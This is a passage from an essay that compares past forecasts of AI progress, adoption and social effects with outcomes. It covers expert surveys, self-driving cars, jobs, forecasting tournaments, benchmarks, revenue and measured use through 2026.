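This pattern is Amara's law applied to capability. The timing of Alexander's check partly explains it, because in 2023 a milestone forecast for 2026 could have come early but could not yet be late. The timing doesn't explain why none of the nine short-range milestones came early.

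The researchers seem to have had no settled view of the longer term. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when she asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a repeat of the survey that included some of the same people. Their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant, while their dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

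Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, also made errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from the site in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices. Prieto notes that this is consistent with AI improving quickly while its effects on the world lag behind. He also doubts that all the measures are relevant. For example, one tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

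### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The first commercial boom in AI came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 the system was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. By then the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

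Whether market forecasts from this boom look right depends on the year in which they are checked. A 1980 forecast of a billion-dollar industry within ten years was correct, but a 1988 forecast of continued growth was wrong, because the market for specialised AI computers had already collapsed and many companies later abandoned systems that were expensive to keep up to date. Forecasters needed to know how many firms would find the programs worth maintaining, which they could not tell from early sales.

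Researchers were more cautious than the sellers. A 1984 article in Fortune described supporters who imagined a diagnostic system better than any doctor, and computer scientists who thought this was many years away. That year, the AI scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that inflated expectations could end in a disaster he called an "AI Winter", and the bust began within about three years.

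In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers that would converse, translate and reason. The project ended in the early 1990s without producing such machines. Mullins's analysts dated useful automatic translation to 2009, and most people first held a free-ranging conversation with a computer after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Measured from 1991, the errors are about +18 years for translation and +31 years for conversation.

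Japan's plan failed, but it affected other countries. American companies formed a research consortium to keep up with Japan, and the British government restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s. People who expected Japan to dominate computing through AI were wrong, but their warnings led their governments to spend money.

### Self-driving cars

The strongest support for the speed claim in AI comes from self-driving cars, because carmakers and analysts gave dates and numbers.

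| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Signed timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013: self-driving technology in several of its models | 2020 | Nissan sells driver assistance only | at least +6 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in large numbers for ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | at least +5 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | A very small share | at least +5 |
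| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Texas in 2025 | at least +6 |
| IHS Automotive, 2014: 230,000 self-driving cars sold in a year | 2025 | A fleet of several thousand driverless taxis worldwide | at least +1 |

Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in a growing number of American cities, and Baidu and other companies ran similar services in China. But Americans make billions of trips a week, so driverless taxis still account for well under one trip in a thousand.

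Most of these forecasters had a reason to name an early date, because they were competing for investors and engineers. Independent experts were more cautious. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves anywhere would not exist until 2075, which may prove much too late. This contrast between insiders and outsiders fits the planning fallacy experiments, so it is only weak evidence that forecasters in general lean early.

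Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. Anyone who dismissed robotaxis in 2025 because the forecasts for 2020 had failed could be underestimating them, as AT&T underestimated mobile phones.

These cases are also a lopsided sample of AI products. Companies promoted expert systems and self-driving cars for years before they worked well, so many people forecast their adoption. Hardly anyone published a dated forecast of how many people would use chatbots, which spread much faster.

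### The 1973 survey of social effects

The earliest careful attempt to foresee AI's social effects was a Delphi survey of AI experts. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked them when various imagined products would appear and what effects those products might have. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974) published results from 41 experts.

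The dates were for prototypes, and most were much too early.

| Product | Prototype expected | Roughly achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification of people | Late 1970s | 1980s for fingerprints, 2010s for faces |
| Factory robot that can see and handle parts | About 1980 | Early 1980s, for simple parts |
| Machine that can learn any game | 1980 | Late 2010s at the earliest |
| Tutor nearly as good as a human teacher | Early 1980s | 2020s |
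| Typewriter that takes dictation as well as a typist | Mid-1980s | About 2022 |

The panel did better on the social effects. It expected machines to displace secretaries, shop workers and production workers, and governments to use automatic identification to monitor people. It thought machines would provide conversation and companionship, which might reduce contact between people. It was also concerned that decisions would end up in fewer hands and that people would have to reconsider what makes them unique. Firschein and his co-authors also asked who should decide whether a machine's built-in judgements were antisocial, and suggested a review board that could recommend laws and safety standards.

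All of these are current issues in 2026, more than 50 years later. The list leaves out others, including fake images, students using AI to write their essays, copyright disputes, and AI-assisted hacking. It also includes some doubtful predictions, such as population pressure from longer lives. Firschein and colleagues presented the effects as possibilities and didn't estimate their size, so nobody can say whether they underestimated them. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that experts don't think about second-order effects. Its list matches what people worry about now more closely than those of the other surveys discussed here.

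Firschein and his co-authors also wrote that they were aware of the tendency that Amara's law describes. They had tested their questionnaire on experts at Amara's Institute for the Future, so the idea may have come from there. Their near-term dates were still too early.

### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 per cent. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, based on how much the work needed dexterity, creativity and social skill.

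Frey and Osborne estimated that nearly half of American jobs could be automated, perhaps within a decade or two, but explicitly did not estimate how many would be. This was mainly a forecast of capability, though many people read it as a forecast that those jobs would disappear. American employment rose by more than 15 million over the next ten years, which refutes that reading but not the original claim.

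Other researchers disputed the method. A 2016 study for the OECD looked at individual workers' tasks, since people in the same occupation often do different things, and put the American share at 9 per cent.

A more serious problem has since appeared in Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations, which pointed readers towards the wrong workers. It gave writers a 4 per cent chance of automation, software developers about the same and graphic designers 8 per cent, but cashiers 97 per cent and taxi drivers 89 per cent. Today's AI can write, program and draw, but few passengers ride in driverless taxis. The ranking was based on a reasonable view of what was hard for computers in 2013. Raising or lowering the 47 per cent estimate would not have corrected it.

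### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

Hinton was partly right about capability, because AI can match radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as spotting signs of cancer in breast scans. He was wrong about employment. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, which uses hundreds of AI models, had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, and demand for scans has kept growing. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

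His advice implied a large social effect that has not happened, so it is a false alarm. If hospitals had followed it, their shortage of radiologists would now be worse. Employment of radiologists could still fall, but that would be more than a decade after he wanted training to stop.

Economists were more careful. The article *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2019, argued that cheaper prediction by machines replaces some human work and makes other work more valuable, and that it was too early to say which effect would be larger. This conclusion does not underestimate AI's effects, but employers cannot plan around it.

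### The One Hundred Year Study

In 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI published its first report, on how AI would affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM, the report gave the consensus of AI researchers and social scientists, who aimed to be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. They considered eight areas of life, including transport, health care, education and employment.

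The panel expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon. It also expected that, as cars became better drivers than people, city-dwellers would own fewer of them and live further from work. These changes depend on the spread of self-driving transport, which has been slow. The panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole occupations in the near term, which describes radiology well.

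The panel's most consequential mistake was about what kind of technology AI would be. It wrote that AI systems were specialised and that each application needed years of focused research and its own construction, which was a fair description in 2016. By 2023 one chatbot could draft a letter, explain a medical result and write a computer program without having been built separately for each task. Because the panel looked for AI's effects one sector at a time, it had little reason to ask what would happen when students, office workers and programmers all began using the same program within a few months.

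## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on current AI

The Stanford panel gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say how much the arrival of general-purpose chatbots should count against it. Since 2021 researchers have often asked forecasters for numbers instead, with a closing date and a rule for settling the answer. Many of these questions have now closed. Most are about how AI performs in tests. Fewer are about revenue, use or public opinion, though these matter more for the speed claim and the consequence claim.

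### The 2022 tournament

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier contests. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to change one another's minds. Their final forecasts date from 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

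By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
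| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so one event that forecasters thought improbable is weak evidence that they were wrong. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 2 in 1,000. But the rapid improvement of large language models lay behind all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

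The forecasters had some warning that predictions of AI progress could be too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on MATH by mid-2022, but it scored 50 per cent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasts in Steinhardt's next contest were again too low, and those of AI experts were lower still. In the 2022 tournament the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so expertise has not helped consistently.

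By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

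#### Capability, deployment or the field

The tournament can't establish that people underestimate what a technology will be able to do and overestimate how quickly anyone will deploy it. All four AI results are test scores, while the climate results are a price and a quantity, so the difference in forecasting errors could just as well come from the two fields. Forecasts of how much people would pay for AI help to separate these explanations, because they concern deployment in the field where forecasters underestimated capability. Most of those that have been scored were too low. Energy forecasts have also erred in both directions, since experts were too pessimistic about the cost of solar panels.

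The stage of the technology could matter too. In 2022 companies sold very little green hydrogen or captured carbon, so forecasters had to rely on plans and promises. In August, while the tournament was running, the US government approved large subsidies for both, which may have made forecasters more optimistic. Test scores for language models, by contrast, were already climbing quickly. The difference again resembles the one between fusion and solar power, though mobile phones were an exception.

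A much larger study suggests that forecasters usually expect too much from technology. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its summary. The researchers checked about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets, where people bet on events. Overall, events that forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance, for example, happened about 30 per cent of the time. But Blizovsky (2026), in *Research from Tel Aviv University* (in Hebrew), reports that forecasters gave probabilities that were too high for events in technology, war and international relations, and too low for elections. Some of the questions closed within hours, and technology questions can be about anything from a product launch to a court case, so the result doesn't contradict the tournament. It does suggest that the large underestimates of AI are unusual.

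#### Who took part, and what beat them

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on all six of these questions. This made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI, which may be partly why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

The experts were also an unusual group. According to comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to spend months arguing about it, so a more typical group of experts might have done worse on the AI questions.

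Individual participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which suited both rules. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

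### Test scores since 2025

The website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The forecasters were enthusiasts, half of whom expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Test | Best score as the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
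|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some people who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny, so their mistake was partly about companies' behaviour. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

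A broader panel did much worse on mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in 2025 and surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel gave. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, again well above the panel's average. AI scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

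Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misjudging the shape of the curve. When a score is growing exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, but he had treated the first more like a rise from 10 to 12. He showed this exponential growth bias even though he was an experienced forecaster who had studied the trend.

The panel's forecasts were still too low in spring 2026. The research group METR measures how long a software task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected the figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published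 a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Predictions of AI's own forecasting ability are another example. In a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals still beat the ten best AI programs that summer, but by too little to rule out chance. Four of the professionals also beat every program individually, so the very best people may still be ahead.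 Cowen was nevertheless much closer than Silver, whose forecast will be at least about nine years too late if the programs pull ahead soon.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The main exception to these underestimates comes from the people who expected the fastest progress. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. They have since graded it by working out a pace for each measurable prediction:

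pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time the world took to reach it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 65 per cent of that in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, if AI takes 12 months to reach a score that the scenario allowed 9 months for, the pace for that prediction is 75 per cent. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would also give an overall pace of 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead.

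*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the first 16 months after the scenario's publication brought the progress it had expected in 12, a signed timing error of about +4 months. This is small compared with most errors in the history of AI forecasting. The scenario described the course of events its creators thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so treating it as their forecast overstates how soon they expected these events.

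Other people's grades are similar, though looser. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track in April 2026, and only four as behind. The rest were just emerging or too early to test. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the 2024 essay of that name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of his main predictions as on track and four as open or too early to grade. It rates one, that freely downloadable models would fade, as clearly wrong.

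Both scorecards depend on the grader's judgement, as Hines's grading of his own forecasts did. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have the further problem of grading their own forecasts, although they published their figures and counted several misses.

### Mathematics

No forecasts about AI have failed more badly than those about the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven problems in 2000, offering a million dollars for each solution, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with the help of AI, followed in November.

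Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, which gives a signed timing error of −28 years. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the expert panel's answers to a similar question, given in August and September 2025. Experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. They disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50 per cent or more.

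Much of the panel's disagreement was about whom to believe. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Optimists often cited this. Pessimists tended to leave it out or discount it as corporate talk, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, though OpenAI published first. Discounting insiders' dates made these forecasts worse, although it would have improved forecasts of self-driving cars.

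The wording of the question also lowered the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains that the Clay institute accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for the answer to be yes by 2027. Mayland put the chance of a yes at 2 per cent by 2027, 40 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2040.

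The solutions arrived in 2026, but the panel's rules include a waiting period, so the 2027 question should still resolve as no. The low forecasts would then score well, although the mathematics surprised many of the people who made them. By making an early event look late, the waiting period will create the opposite problem to that of unrealised forecasts, where leaving out late events makes forecasters look too cautious.

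Forecasters on Metaculus were no better prepared. They rightly gave almost no chance of a yes on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), which closed on 30 June 2025. In November 2025 they gave a 38 per cent chance of a yes on isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and they were forecasting when a peer-reviewed journal would publish work that an AI had done independently, so their error is smaller than it looks.

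### The Remote Labor Index

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to train AI on. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested AI on messier work in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that people had done for pay, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent each for its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

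The participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey could not have predicted these scores, because the index did not yet exist. The nearest forecast is in *AI 2027*, which predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. A score of 2.5 per cent fits that description well.

A bold forecaster who saw the first result and expected the score to double every six months would have predicted about 11 per cent for November 2026. The score actually doubled about four times in 13 months, or about once every three months. She couldn't safely extend that rate either, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent.

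The index measures capability, although it uses paid work. An agent's success on a project doesn't show that any client has hired an agent, and clients may care about things the index leaves out, such as whom to hold responsible for a mistake.

### Revenue, use and public attention

Revenue is the best-recorded measure of what happens outside the tests. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income projected over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from the $6.4 billion estimate.

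Forecasters underestimated AI revenue again in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* had the largest company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. It overestimated progress in capability but underestimated growth in sales, the reverse of what the speed claim implies. Some revenue forecasts erred upwards, though. AI revenue in June 2026 was behind the roughly $100 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast in *Situational Awareness*, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

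Revenue can grow fivefold because five times as many people subscribe or because the same companies run far more agents, so its growth doesn't necessarily reflect wider adoption. The panel also forecast use directly, though over a short period. Most members expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, and the measured figure was 5.7 per cent.

Forecasters overestimated how strongly the public and governments would react. The 2025 respondents expected the share of Americans calling computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 per cent to 2 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only about 0.6 per cent. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who thought that job losses and worries about safety would make the subject more prominent. Public attention was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*, according to its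 writers. They wonder whether they chose a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They also expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened.

Among the scored AI forecasts, those about these second-order effects come closest to testing the consequence claim, and forecasters overestimated the effects. But there are only a few such forecasts, and the forecasters think about AI all the time and may have assumed that everyone else soon would.

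The table gathers the resolved forecasts by subject.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 2022 tournament: average probability of 9.7% (superforecasters) and 24.6% (experts) for four AI results | All four happened | Too low |
| Test scores | 2025 survey: five tests | Two about right, two higher, one lower than forecast | Mixed, slightly too low |
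| Test scores | Expert panel: tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Too low |
| Capability, mainly | *AI 2027*: overall pace | 70–90% as fast | Slightly too fast |
| Mathematics | AI researchers, 2024: a famous open problem solved in about 2054 | 2026 | Too late, −28 years |
| Revenue | 2025 survey: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low |
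| Use | Expert panel: 4% of work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| Public attention | 2025 survey: 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| Economy | Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or jobs by 2026 | None so far | About right |

The rows are not independent, because a forecaster who underestimated progress in software would probably have been too low on test scores, revenue and use. Several rows also cover only about a year.

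The 2025 respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 30 per cent chance that it would raise the rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. But these ratings are closer to a measure of capability than to a record of harm.

### Moving dates and open questions

Surveys of AI researchers cover much longer periods, so most of their answers can't be scored yet, but we can check how the answers change. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey taken the year before, ahead of ChatGPT's release.

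If forecasters use their evidence well, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expected to move a date earlier could move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. But these forecasts have moved in both directions. The researchers' date moved later between 2016 and 2019, though not significantly, and then earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast dates later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

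Members of the expert panel have also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society, which they rate on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average estimate for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody will know for years which set of estimates was better.

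The panel also considers harmful effects. About two-thirds of the experts think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major deadly event by 2050.

Answers about such distant effects depend heavily on the form of the question. In a survey alongside the 2022 tournament, members of the public estimated the risk of human extinction as about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. The tournament also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-run questions and opinions about long-run risk, so good short-run forecasts give little guidance on who is right about the long run. In *Explaining a subtle but important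 error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that one of the panel's scenario questions mixed people's beliefs about AI with their beliefs about what the panel would later say, and the institute corrected its description.

The panel's adoption forecasts already allow for delay. Experts expect AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6 per cent of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5 per cent in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040. Several explained that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to win approval.

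The experts were bolder about driverless taxis, which provided 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 7.3 per cent in 2027, which would require the share to triple each year. Mayland, the superforecaster, assumed it would double each year, reaching 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city.

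## Measured use and effects of AI since 2023, against what was expected

People have now been using ChatGPT and its rivals for four years, long enough to compare some forecasts from 2023 and 2024 with surveys and official statistics. Forecasters seldom said how many people would use AI by a given date, so some measurements have no matching forecast and others have only a forecast of a slightly different quantity.

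### How many people use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of Americans using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to three-quarters, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The highest comes from a trade association of technology companies, which benefits from high numbers. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports this estimate, which counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code). Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* presents an academic survey of people aged 18 to 64. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study of employees by the polling company Gallup and two non-profit groups. For businesses, the main source is the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, conducted every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and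 *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) both chart its results.

| Measure (United States) | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | November 2026 | 75% | Wham |
| People aged 18–64 who use it | August 2026 | 60.8% | Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Adults who use it every day | November 2026 | 30% | Wham |
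| Employees who use AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
| Firms with 250 or more staff that use AI | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| All firms that use AI | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | August 2026 | 5.3% | Harvard University |
| Working hours it saves, by workers' own estimates | August 2026 | 2.1% | Harvard University |

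The share of working hours spent using AI is more useful for judging its economic effects than the number of people who have tried it. If the 40.5 per cent of workers who use AI account for all of those hours, the average user spends about 13 per cent of working time with it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week, and saves about two hours.

Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 per cent, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The share of all work hours in which it was used rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users, unlike the growth in household electricity use after 1930, which came mostly from homes using more of it.

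These figures fluctuate. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 45.2 per cent of workers used it for their jobs in May 2026, but that the share was nearly five points lower in August. So many people are unlikely to have given it up over one summer.

AI use at work is also thinly spread. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80 per cent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that in only 40 per cent do at least half use it. The share of individual job tasks for which at least half of workers use it is below 3 per cent.

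#### Why surveys of firms disagree

At the end of 2025 the Census Bureau's survey put adoption at about 18 per cent of firms. A survey by the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. According to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note attributes such gaps to differences in whom researchers ask, how they word the question and how much use they count as adoption. Firm size also makes a large difference. If one company with 1,000 workers uses AI and nine companies with ten workers each don't, 10 per cent of firms have adopted it but 92 per cent of workers are at a firm that has.

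The Census Bureau has also changed its question about AI use. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, when the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services, 3.7 per cent said yes. By late 2025 about 10 per cent did. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure immediately rose to about 18 per cent.

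Short runs of data have also misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large companies seemed to be falling, from about 14 to 12 per cent. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use by those companies had risen from about 30 per cent in February 2026, under the broader question, to 40.7 per cent in October.

#### Adoption against forecasts

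The accuracy of the few forecasts of firms' AI adoption depends on the survey used to check them. In early 2024 economists at the Census Bureau used firms' own plans to predict that about 6.6 per cent would be using AI by that autumn. About 6 per cent were, so the forecast was slightly too high. The consulting firm Gartner predicted in October 2023 that more than 80 per cent of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026. The Census Bureau's figure was about half that, even for large companies.

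Gartner's forecast looks much more accurate when compared with surveys of managers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used some kind of AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel somewhat underestimated how much work people would do with AI by the end of 2025.

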